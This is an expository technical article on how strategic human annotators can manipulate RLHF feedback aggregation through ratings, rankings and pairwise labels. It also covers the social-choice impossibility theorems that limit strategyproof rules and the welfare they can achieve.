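# Strategyproof Aggregation of Human Feedback Against Strategic Annotators

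## How human feedback trains a model, and why an annotator might misreport

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, mainly large language models, on human judgments of its outputs. RLHF methods typically assume that the people who give these judgments, called annotators or labelers, report what they think. But an annotator may misreport to finish sooner, earn more, or push the model toward an opinion they favour. A growing body of research therefore looks for strategyproof aggregation rules. An aggregation rule turns many people's feedback into one trained model, and it is strategyproof if honest reporting is each annotator's best choice. This research draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own ends.

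### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text. The pre-trained model writes fluently but also reproduces biased or harmful patterns in that text. RLHF comes next, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators compare possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version, in which an annotator sees a prompt with a pair of outputs and marks the better one. Other versions ask for rankings or numerical scores. Second, where several annotators judged the same outputs, the developer combines their labels, for example by majority rule. Third, the developer fits a reward model, which can score even outputs that no annotator saw. Fourth,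 the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

An annotator supplies only a choice between two texts, so the developer needs a formula that links choices to scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the score of output $y$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

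If two responses have equal scores, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is one half. A lead of one point raises it to about 73 percent, and a lead of two points to about 88 percent. The developer fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If annotators chose $y_1$ in 73 of 100 comparisons with $y_2$, the best-fitting score for $y_1$ is about one point higher than the score for $y_2$. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

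*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines the training target for the last step as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model that entered this stage. Without the penalty, training tends to find degenerate text that scores well. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so the question of whose preferences count remains.

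The question of misreporting arises because the procedure produces one score for everybody. When annotators disagree, fitting the scores also settles their disagreement, a point central to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Conitzer and colleagues call the usual result an opaque or flawed form of aggregation, since nobody chose the voting rule. A manipulator can have a wide effect because the reward model generalizes, so a label on one pair shifts the scores of many outputs that nobody compared.

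### Who gives the feedback

Most published work relies on paid annotators. Conitzer and colleagues list the channels: the crowdwork marketplace Mechanical Turk, the freelance site Upwork, the firms Scale AI and Lionbridge, and platforms that researchers built for the purpose. Users of a finished product and red-teamers, who probe a model for faults, can also supply judgments. Developers sometimes consult the public. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, an outside body chosen to be representative writes principles, and a language model judges outputs by them. Economists have also studied cases where several parties, such as groups of customers, each bring a complete reward model and the developer has to combine them.

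Annotators have different incentives. A contractor may never use the model and care only about the hourly rate. A member of the public who is consulted may be unpaid but care a lot about what the model tells other people.

### What a truthful report is

An annotator can misreport only if there is some truth for the report to depart from. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and although he does not discuss strategic behaviour, each role implies its own standard of honesty.

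In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. His main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and set a soft threshold of 75 percent agreement with their own judgments when selecting annotators. In this role, an honest annotator reports a sincere estimate of what the designers would choose, and one who knowingly labels by personal taste instead is misreporting.

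Annotators can also serve as sources of evidence. For example, researchers at Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. An honest annotator in this role states a belief, either about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community finds offensive. In the third role, a random or representative group of annotators has the authority to decide how the model should behave because of who its members are, like a small legislature. An honest member reports a personal preference or a considered view of what the rule should be.

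The theory of strategyproof aggregation usually assumes that each annotator has preferences over the trained model and that the aim is to satisfy them, which suits the authority role best. Under extension, where annotators extend the designers' judgment, a developer has no reason to care whether the model pleases its contractors and can overrule them. The role also affects which checks make sense. Gold questions, which have known answers and are hidden among ordinary ones, suit extension. Where feedback is supposed to express a population's preferences, Coyne advises against gold questions and against scoring annotators by their agreement with each other, because honest people will differ. Instructions often leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a reader could take this to mean company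 policy, community standards or a personal view. An odd-looking label may therefore come from an honest person who read the task differently.

### Three motives

The most ordinary motive is saving effort. Comparing two long answers takes reading and sometimes fact-checking, and an annotator on piece rates earns the same for a guess unless somebody checks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a company that can inspect only a limited sample of an annotator's work. AI assistance makes the problem worse because, according to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), when an AI tool is already highly reliable, people's effort barely improves the result, so paying for accuracy gives them little reason to add any. Preference data are also hard to check because, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), there is typically no true label, and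 the quality of the finished model is a late and noisy signal of any one person's work.

Even a diligent annotator can misreport to earn more. If a firm pays or retains annotators according to how often they match a reference answer, those who disagree with the reference earn more by guessing it than by reporting their own opinion. They may work hard at the guess, so a scheme that only detects laziness will miss the misreporting.

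Annotators may also misreport to steer the model itself. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes how annotators who know how the developer combines feedback can misreport so that the aggregate moves toward their own preference. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of annotators who misreport to amplify a bias or reinforce a narrative they like. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises the same concern about red-teamers and users. Motives can also be mixed, as in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), where crowd workers choose their reports to gain influence or payment over the long run.

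A single line of algebra can hold all three. Let $D_i$ be the feedback that annotator $i$ reports, and let $\pi$ be the trained model. A payment rule is a function $p_i(D_1,\dots,D_k)$ that fixes what annotator $i$ receives, given the reports of all $k$ annotators. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the value that annotator $i$ places on the model and $c_i$ the cost of the effort spent, the annotator's overall payoff is

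$$u_i = J_i(\pi) + p_i(D_1,\dots,D_k) - c_i.$$

Annotators may misreport to save effort, to earn more pay or to steer the model. These motives act through $c_i$, $p_i$ and $J_i$ respectively, and a remedy has to change the term behind the misreport. Gold questions and random audits discourage careless work by tying $p_i$ to effort. Where no correct answer exists, peer prediction can do this similarly by paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Both methods need to account for annotators who seek pay, because a crude bonus for agreement rewards conformity.

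These measures do little against an annotator who lies to steer the model. Such an annotator can answer honestly whenever a reference answer exists and lie only on contested questions that have none. Better remedies include aggregation rules that leave little to gain from lying, such as those based on a median; differential privacy, which limits how far one person's data can move the result; and charging each group for its influence. Payments for honesty can still help if they exceed what the annotator would gain from a different model. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and look for rules that don't need them.

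### Noise and sabotage

Annotators give many false labels without any motive to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. In an experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, the experimenter secretly swapped participants' recorded preferences between texts, and participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. These errors do not always average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how working conditions can shift many annotators' labels in the same direction, even when they work independently. Incentives do not correct these problems, because they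 cannot make people report a stable preference they don't have.

At the other extreme, an annotator may want only to damage the model. Research on corrupted feedback looks for training methods that still work when an adversary controls some fraction of the labels and alters them in the most damaging way. Strategic annotators want something for themselves, so a rule that removes the gain from lying removes their reason to lie. Such a rule does not deter an attacker who wants only damage. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an attacker who wants one particular output from the model fits the steering case.

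### Strategyproofness and social welfare

Write $f$ for the aggregation rule, so that $f(D_1,\dots,D_k)$ is the trained model, and $D_{-i}$ for everyone's feedback except annotator $i$'s. The rule is strategyproof if, for every annotator $i$, every false report $\tilde D_i$ and every possible $D_{-i}$,

$$J_i\big(f(D_i^*, D_{-i})\big) \ge J_i\big(f(\tilde D_i, D_{-i})\big),$$

where $D_i^*$ is the truthful report. Economists also call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. If the developer makes payments, the full payoff $u_i$ takes the place of $J_i$. The rule is approximately strategyproof if a lie can gain at most a small amount $\varepsilon$:

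$$J_i\big(f(D_i^*, D_{-i})\big) \ge J_i\big(f(\tilde D_i, D_{-i})\big) - \varepsilon.$$

Labels in the Bradley-Terry model are partly random, so Kleine Buening and colleagues compare expected values. In their version, an annotator lies by adopting a false set of preferences and labelling consistently from it. They exclude flipping individual labels after the fact because, they argue, it would be hard to tell manipulation from the correction of noise. Both definitions cover only one liar at a time, not a group that coordinates or one person with several accounts. Protection against multiple accounts is a separate property, which social choice theorists call false-name-proofness.

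A rule could be strategyproof and useless. One that ignores all feedback gives nobody a reason to lie. A second standard therefore measures how well the model serves the annotators, and the usual choice is social welfare, the average of their utilities:

$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi).$$

This is a sensible target only if the annotators represent the people whom the model should serve, which Kleine Buening and colleagues assume outright. The approximation ratio compares a rule's result with the best achievable model $\pi^*$:

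$$\alpha(\pi) = \frac{W(\pi)}{W(\pi^*)}.$$

A ratio of 1 is perfect. The two standards conflict, and without further assumptions no strategyproof method in this setting can guarantee a ratio above $1/k$.

### A lie that pays

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a small example to show that an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, can be manipulated. Two numbers describe each output, which could stand for brevity and caution. Annotator 1 cares only about the first and has true preferences $(1,0)$, while annotator 2 cares only about the second and has $(0,1)$. An annotator's utility from an output is the sum of its features, weighted by the annotator's preferences. Output $a$ has features $(1/2, 1/2)$ and output $b$ has $(3/4, 0)$. The method estimates each annotator's weights from the labels and picks the output with the highest total estimated utility. With enough labels, the estimates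 match whatever weights the annotators report.

| Output | Annotator 1, true | Annotator 2, true | True total | Annotator 1, reporting $(1,-1)$ | Total from reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $b$ | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both annotators report truthfully, the method selects $a$. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and reports $(1,-1)$, the method selects $b$. Annotator 1's utility then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and annotator 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. The true total utility falls from 1 to 3/4, an approximation ratio of 3/4.

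The false report cancels annotator 2's honest $(0,1)$. The two reports add up to $(1,0)$, which is annotator 1's true preference, so the method serves annotator 1 alone. The lie is also hard to spot in the labels, because in comparisons of $a$ with $b$ it only exaggerates a preference that annotator 1 really has. By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotator 1 picks $b$ over $a$ in about 56 percent of these comparisons when honest and about 68 percent when lying.

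MaxMin-RLHF uses a different notion of fairness, selecting the output that is best for the worst-off annotator, but it can also be manipulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues change only annotator 2's preferences, to $(1/2, 1/2)$, and the same false report again moves the choice from $a$ to $b$. Exaggeration appears to matter a good deal. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses the limiting case in which labels carry no randomness, so annotators can misstate only which output they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Under its assumptions, RLHF then converges to a strategyproof rule.

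To find the report $(1,-1)$, annotator 1 had to know both the method and annotator 2's preferences. Few contract workers know either. Conitzer and colleagues accept that this ignorance may weaken the incentive to manipulate, but they would not rely on it, for the same reason engineers do not rely on secrecy to keep a computer system safe.

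## How ratings, pairwise comparisons and rankings can be manipulated

How far an annotator can overstate a preference depends on whether the developer collects ratings, rankings or pairwise comparisons, but an annotator can benefit from misreporting preferences in any of these formats.

### Ratings

Suppose five annotators rate one output from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10. Each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their honest rating. If the developer takes the mean, the score is 6. The annotator whose honest rating is 4 can lower it to 5.2 by reporting 0.

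The others can misreport too. The annotator whose honest rating is 6 can raise the mean back to 6 by reporting 10. If everyone keeps adjusting, the mean can settle only at 5, with the lowest annotator reporting 0, the highest two reporting 10, and the middle two reporting numbers that add up to 5. The median of the honest ratings is already 5, and the false report of 0 doesn't change it. The annotator whose honest rating is 4 could move the median only by reporting more than 5, which would raise it. In general, an annotator whose honest rating is below the median can only raise it by lying, and one whose rating is above it can only lower it, so neither gains.

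Developers can end up using the mean without choosing it, because they usually fit scores to ratings by least squares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this method gives each output its mean rating, which minimizes the squared error. Minimizing the absolute error instead would give the median.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, presents the median rule as strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. This restriction suits an annotator who cares about the score itself. An annotator who wants to steer the model cares about which output wins, and may therefore still gain by lying. Suppose a rival output has a median rating of 5.5, and one of the annotators who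 gave the first output a 5 gives the rival a 3. By raising the 5 to a 10, this annotator lifts the first output's median to 6, and it beats the rival.

The median also ignores how strong preferences are. The highest rating in the example could be 6 instead of 10 and the median would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 of 100 users lose one point of utility from reading about the grant and 20 gain ten points. The mean effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but the median effect is a loss of one point, so a developer who goes by the median would leave out the grant. The mean counts the 20 students' gain in full, but it would do the same for 20 people who only pretended to need the grant.

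### Rankings

An annotator who ranks outputs can widen the gap between two of them by placing others in between, even without a score to inflate. Under the Borda count, a standard voting rule that converts positions into points, each ranking of three outputs gives 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and 0 to the last.

Suppose three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two who prefer B report B, C, A instead, A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7. Voting theorists call this burying. If only one of them did this, A and B would tie at 7, which would still help that annotator if a coin toss breaks ties.

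The lie works only because C is on the list. With only A and B, A wins 3–2, and B's supporters have no useful lie. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a group's ordering of two options should depend only on how each person orders those two. The Borda count breaks this condition but satisfies a weaker one, described in Stanford's chapter, which lets the group's ordering also depend on how many options each person places between the two. Annotators can change that number by lying. In a list of ten outputs, an annotator who honestly ranks B first and A second gives B a lead of one point over A, and can raise that lead to nine by moving A to the bottom.

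Burying can leave every annotator worse off. If three annotators favor A, three favor B, and all six bury the other side's favorite, A, B and C get 6 points each. A random tie-break could then select C, which all six would honestly rank last.

Other ways of counting rankings invite other lies. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
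| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count selects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A can make B win by moving C to last place. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and passes each of its votes to that voter's next choice. Here it removes C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A is the last choice of the same nine voters, and two of them can stop it from winning by putting C first. B then has the fewest first places and is removed, and C beats A by 15 to 8. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, every rule that picks one winner from rankings without using chance and lets three or more options win can be manipulated by misreported rankings, unless it is a dictatorship.

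### Pairwise comparisons

An annotator choosing between two outputs can report only which one they prefer, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. If a developer held a separate majority vote on each pair, nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. But RLHF fits one set of scores to all the comparisons, so an output's score depends on how it did against every output it was compared with.

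Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks the outputs by their Borda count. Up to a constant factor, the Borda count of $a$ is the sum over all its opponents $b$ of $p(a,b)$, the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ in which annotators choose $a$. This agrees with the points version, because an output gets one point in a ranking for each output ranked below it.

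The proof is short. At the best fit, every output $a$ satisfies

$$\lambda r(a) + \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b).$$

The right side is the Borda count. The sum on the left is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for $a$, and $\lambda r(a)$ comes from a small penalty on large scores. If one output has a higher score than another, its left side is larger, so its Borda count is larger too.

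The proof relies on several conditions:

- The developer compares every pair of outputs equally often.
- The data are unlimited.
- The reward model can give each output any score.
- The developer adds the penalty, which guarantees a single solution.

The result does not require annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. To test it, Siththaranjan and colleagues built an artificial case in which each output has a number between 0 and 1. An output below 0.8 is worth its number to everyone, while one above 0.8 is worth twice its number to half the annotators and nothing to the rest. An output at 0.81 has a slightly higher average value than one at 0.79, yet it wins only about 46 percent of its comparisons, compared with 89 percent for the output at 0.79. The fitted scores followed the Borda count closely and differed from the average value.

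Burying therefore works through pairwise labels too. If the five annotators from the ranking example each label all three pairs, they produce 15 labels. B's two supporters bury A by each flipping one label to choose C over A.

| Comparison | Honest labels | After the two flips |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| A against C | 5–0 | 3–2 |
| B against C | 5–0 | 5–0 |
| Total wins for A, B, C | 8, 7, 0 | 6, 7, 2 |

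After the flips, the best-fitting scores without the penalty put B about 0.3 points above A. The reward model then predicts that annotators prefer B to A 58 percent of the time, although A wins 60 percent of the direct comparisons. C loses every comparison in the honest column, so an unpenalised fit would push its score down without limit, which is why the proof needs the penalty.

Stanford's chapter extends the Borda interpretation to direct preference optimization, with opponents drawn from the starting model. It also warns that this interpretation can fail in practice, because developers may show some kinds of output more often than others and different groups of annotators may label different pairs. Both change the voting rule without making it safe from manipulation. They make manipulation harder to plan, though, because annotators do not choose which pairs they see, and a flipped label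 on A against C helps only if that pair comes up.

### When the model answers by chance

The Borda result identifies the highest-scoring output. If the developer's model always produced that output, the two flipped labels would mean that every user got B instead of A. But language models usually choose their answers partly at random, and this can reverse the incentive.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyses a model that chooses between two possible answers to each query with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Its main assumptions are that utilities are linear, meaning weighted sums of output features as in the earlier example of brevity and caution, and that the mix of queries is the same in training and in use. Under these assumptions, each annotator gets the same expected utility from pooled RLHF as from a lottery that draws an annotator at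 random for each query and answers as that person would label it.

The equivalence comes from maximum likelihood fitting, which matches the model's choice frequencies to the annotators' label frequencies after weighting both by the features and averaging over queries. Utilities are sums of the same features, so their averages match too, though they can differ on any single query.

The A, B and C example also fits these assumptions if each output counts as its own feature and the three pairs come up equally often. Suppose B's supporters get a utility of 2 from B, 1 from A and 0 from C. With honest labels, the model chooses A over B 60 percent of the time and never gives C, so their average utility is about 1.47. After the flips, it chooses B over A 58 percent of the time, but it also gives C in 22 percent of the queries that offer A or C and 18 percent of those that offer B or C. Their average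 utility falls to 1.33, exactly what the lottery would give them. The flips therefore hurt B's supporters here, although they help them when the model always gives its top-scoring output.

Honest voting is optimal in this example because the labels contain no randomness, and pooled RLHF is strategyproof in that limiting case. An annotator's utility is a sum over queries, and each vote affects only its own query's term. A false vote therefore makes the annotator's less preferred answer more likely on that query and gains nothing on the others. If each annotator also has the same weight on every query, the rule is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which one annotator chosen at random decides.

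Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels are noisy, so an annotator can gain by exaggerating a preference. Suppose an annotator's true scores for two answers differ by one point. Labelling as though the gap were two points raises the preferred answer's share of labels from 73 to 88 percent, and labelling as though it were five points raises the share above 99 percent. With five equally weighted annotators, the trained model's chance of giving that answer rises by about 3 percentage points in the first case and about 5 in the second. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a larger exaggeration always benefits the annotator more than a smaller one, whatever the other annotators do, so there is no best report. The gain is limited, however, because an annotator cannot choose the preferred answer more than 100 percent of the time.

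If all annotators exaggerate without limit, their labels lose their randomness, the outcome approaches a random dictatorship, and the developer learns nothing about how strongly people feel. The outcome is also close to a random dictatorship when labels are honest and only slightly noisy. The bound on the difference shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive, but it depends on the query where each annotator is closest to indifferent, so a single near-tie for one annotator can make the bound weak.

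Whether annotators gain by flipping labels depends heavily on the assumption about queries. If they label all three pairs but users' queries only compare A with B, flipping labels helps them even without noise. It raises the chance of B from 40 to 58 percent, and it cannot backfire through C, which never appears. The paper concedes that developers may not know the distribution of users' queries. It gives more support for the linearity assumption, which it checks on four sets of human choices, including preferences over language model responses from 2,387 annotators. Adding squared features improved predictions on both measures only for choices about kidney allocation. Treating quadratic utilities as linear lost at most 4 percent of the achievable welfare. These checks show that linear utilities are a reasonable approximation in those datasets, but they do not test whether annotators exaggerate.

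Ordinary RLHF produces a model between one that always gives its top-scoring output and one that follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A weaker penalty for drifting from the earlier model brings the result closer to always giving the top-scoring output, and should increase what an annotator gains by ranking a rival output lower than they think it deserves.

### Strength of preference and room to exaggerate

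Developers can learn the most about strength of preference from ratings, provided that annotators use the scale in the same way, and much less from comparisons. In the Pell Grant example, 80 users who mildly dislike the information and 80 who hate it would produce the same comparison labels if the labels contained no randomness. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the ordering by average utility from comparison data, even with unlimited comparisons.

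The Borda count roughly captures how strongly people prefer one output to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for an output with the output's percentile in that person's ranking of all the outputs. An output that would transform someone's life therefore counts for little more than one the person only narrowly ranks first. This gives too little weight to people with urgent needs, but it also limits how much an extremist or a liar can add to an output's score.

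| Feedback and rule | What it reveals about strength | Profitable lie | What limits the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, mean | Size of the preference, on a shared scale | Report an extreme number | Ends of the scale |
| Ratings, median | Only which side of the middle a rating falls on | Cross the middle to help one output beat another | Ratings next to the median |
| Rankings, Borda count | Number of outputs placed between two others | Bury the main rival | Length of the list |
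| Pairwise labels without noise | Direction only, for each pair | Flip labels so that the rival loses to weak outputs | Number of opponents; the lie can backfire if the model answers by chance |
| Pairwise labels with noise | How consistently the annotator prefers one output | Label more consistently than is honest | Complete consistency |

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might let people choose their own format, such as approval votes, rankings or ratings given as a range. This would help honest people say what they think. It would also let a strategic annotator choose whichever format gives the most influence, so the developer would have to cap how much one person can contribute in each format. Approval votes leave little room for exaggeration, since an annotator can only approve or disapprove. But someone who mildly likes two outputs can still withhold approval from one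 to help the other win.

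## Proofs that strategyproof aggregation costs social welfare

Under the usual rules for combining reports, annotators could gain by lying in every feedback format in the previous section. Theorems from the 1970s limit how much a cleverer rule can help. Roughly, a rule that handles any preferences people might have and never rewards a lie must either follow one person or consider only two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues used these theorems to work out how much social welfare RLHF loses when it is made strategyproof.

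### Rules without chance

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the central result for voting systems that do not use chance, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any voting rule that meets these conditions:

- A finite number of people each submit a strict ranking of the options.
- People may submit any ranking, and the rule picks a winner for every combination of rankings.
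- The rule picks exactly one winner and does not use chance.
- At least three options can win.
- The rule is strategyproof.

Every such rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person's favourite among the options that can win always wins. This result requires at least three options. With only two, majority voting is strategyproof because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less.

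A case with two annotators and three outputs, A, B and C, shows why the theorem holds. If a strategyproof rule lets each output win for some reports, then A must win whenever both annotators rank it first. Suppose A wins for some pair of reports, and annotator 1 switches to a ranking with A first. A must still win, because otherwise an annotator who truly held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one. The same reasoning applies when annotator 2 then switches to a ranking with A first.

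Now let annotator 1 report A, B, C and annotator 2 report B, A, C. C cannot win, because annotator 2 could then put A first and get A. Suppose A wins. As long as annotator 1 reports A, B, C, no report from annotator 2 can make B win, because an annotator 2 who truly ranked B, A, C would gain by using it. If some report could make C win, an annotator 2 who truly ranked B, C, A would get C, the best result available. But annotator 1 could then put B first, and B would win because both rank it first. Annotator 1 prefers B to C and so would gain by lying, which strategyproofness forbids. A must therefore win whatever annotator 2 reports.

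Annotator 1 therefore always gets A by ranking it first. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that one of the two annotators has the same power over B, and one has it over C. Both times it must be annotator 1, because the rule cannot guarantee both annotators their favourites when these differ. Annotator 1 is therefore a dictator. If B had won the original contest, annotator 2 would be the dictator.

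The same problem arises in RLHF, where annotators submit labels or ratings instead of rankings. Gibbard's proof covers game forms, which specify each player's possible moves and the resulting outcomes but not the players' preferences, and labels and ratings both count as moves. *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides by Vlek, gives the general result that every "straightforward" game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial. A game form is straightforward if each player, whatever their preferences, has a move that is best regardless of what the others do.

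A reward model orders all the outputs instead of picking one. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that, under its definition of strategyproofness for rankings, even a rule that returns a whole ranking cannot be strategyproof while also respecting unanimous agreement and treating all voters alike. The proof relied on a computer, and the smallest version in the paper works through roughly 200 combinations of rankings.

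### Rules that use chance

A developer could also choose outcomes partly at random. Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that this allows more strategyproof rules, though not many. He considered rules that turn strict rankings into a probability for each option, and proved that every strategyproof one is a lottery over unilateral rules, where only one person can affect the result, and duple rules, where only two fixed options can ever win.

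The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that a strategyproof rule without chance is a dictatorship or has at most two possible winners. The result about mixtures of one-person and two-option rules comes from Gibbard's later work. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit it to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in a proof sketch, but their full proof cites Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), which extends the result from rankings to any format with finitely many possible reports.

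A unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship. *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) gives the example of a lottery over one fixed voter's top few choices. The voter has no reason to lie, because a lie could only replace a top choice with something worse. It also describes a duple rule that picks between two fixed candidates, giving each a probability equal to the share of voters who prefer it.

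Gibbard's 1977 paper also proves that a strategyproof rule must be a random dictatorship if it never selects an option when there is another that everyone prefers. If the rule also never produces a lottery when there is another lottery that everyone prefers, it must be an ordinary dictatorship, in which one fixed person always decides.

### What one liar can do to an existing method

Kleine Buening and colleagues first examine methods that are not strategyproof. Besides the two-annotator examples of brevity and caution, they give one that shows how much damage a single annotator can do to Pessimistic Social Welfare.

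Suppose there are ten annotators and three output features, and that each annotator's weight vector and each output's feature vector has length at most 1. Annotator 1 cares only about the second feature and has weights $(0,1,0)$. The other nine care only about the first, and each has weights $(1/9,0,0)$. Nobody cares about the third feature, but annotator 1 reports weights of $(0,0,1)$.

| Output | Features | Annotator 1's true utility | True total for the other nine | True total for all ten | Total from reports |
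|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (0.990, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| $b$ | (0, 0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

The method picks $b$ because its reported total is higher, and true welfare falls by about 90 percent. If $b$ has 0.01 of the second feature, and the other numbers change slightly to match, welfare falls by 99 percent. Kleine Buening and colleagues bring the loss as close to 100 percent as they like by shrinking the amount of the second feature in $b$ further.

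The liar's gain shrinks at the same rate, though. Annotator 1 gains 0.1 in the first version and 0.01 in the second, so even a small disincentive to lie would prevent the most destructive lies of this type. The example also requires the other nine annotators to care much less than the limit allows. If each of them had a weight of 1 on the first feature, $a$ would have a total of about 8.9, and annotator 1 could not change the outcome. A developer could therefore block this lie by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, but that would not make the method strategyproof. In the earlier example, where annotator 1 reports $(1,-1)$ instead of an honest $(0,1)$, the false report still makes output $b$ beat $a$ after rescaling, by about 0.53 to 0.50.

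### Turning a vote into an RLHF problem

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that any strategyproof RLHF method has an approximation ratio of at most $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of annotators. This means that in the worst case it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. With ten annotators, the worst-case loss is at least 90 percent.

The proof turns the RLHF method into a voting rule. It converts any election among $m$ options into an RLHF problem with a single prompt and $m$ possible outputs, one for each option. Each output has its own feature, so an annotator's weights can give it any value independently of the others. Each voter becomes an annotator who values their first choice at 1, their second at $1-\delta$ for a very small $\delta$, and the output in each position $j \geq 3$ at $\delta(m-j)$. With four outputs and $\delta = 0.01$, the values are 1, 0.99, 0.01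 and 0. The winner of the election is the option whose output the RLHF method selects from these annotators' feedback.

If the RLHF method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule, because any lie that helped a voter would also help the matching annotator. Suppose the method always lost less than $(k-1)/k$ of the best welfare. Then the voting rule could not be a dictatorship, because the dictator might rank $a_1$ first and $a_2$ second while everyone else ranked $a_2$ first and $a_1$ last. The dictator's choice would have a total welfare of 1, while $a_2$ would have almost $k$, so the loss could come arbitrarily close to $(k-1)/k$.

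At least three outputs must also be able to win. When all annotators have the same ranking, the method has to select their first or second choice, because everything lower is nearly worthless. It couldn't do this if the annotators' top two choices were both outputs that could never win. So at most one output can be excluded, and with four or more outputs at least three can win. The voting rule would then be strategyproof with at least three possible winners and no dictator, which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out.

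This argument assumes that the same preferences always lead to the same model. Because labels are partly random, this is strictly true only with unlimited data. With finite data, the model depends partly on chance even if the developer didn't intend a lottery, so the proof needs Gibbard's later theorems.

### Ten annotators and a shared second choice

For rules that use chance, the proof relies on a case in which everyone has the same second choice. Suppose each of ten annotators has a private favourite, worth 1 to that annotator and 0 to the other nine, and a shared output is worth 0.99 to all ten. Any rule that follows one person's first choice produces an average utility of 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the shared output. Choosing that person at random makes no difference, because every annotator's first choice is a private favourite.

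Under the lottery, each annotator has an expected utility of 0.1, so all ten would rather have the shared output for certain. An annotator who named the shared output instead of their private favourite would lose only 0.001 in expected utility (a 1-in-10 chance of losing 0.01) and would raise the expected utility of each of the other nine by 0.099. Nobody does so, because under a strategyproof rule each annotator does best by truthfully reporting even the slightest preference.

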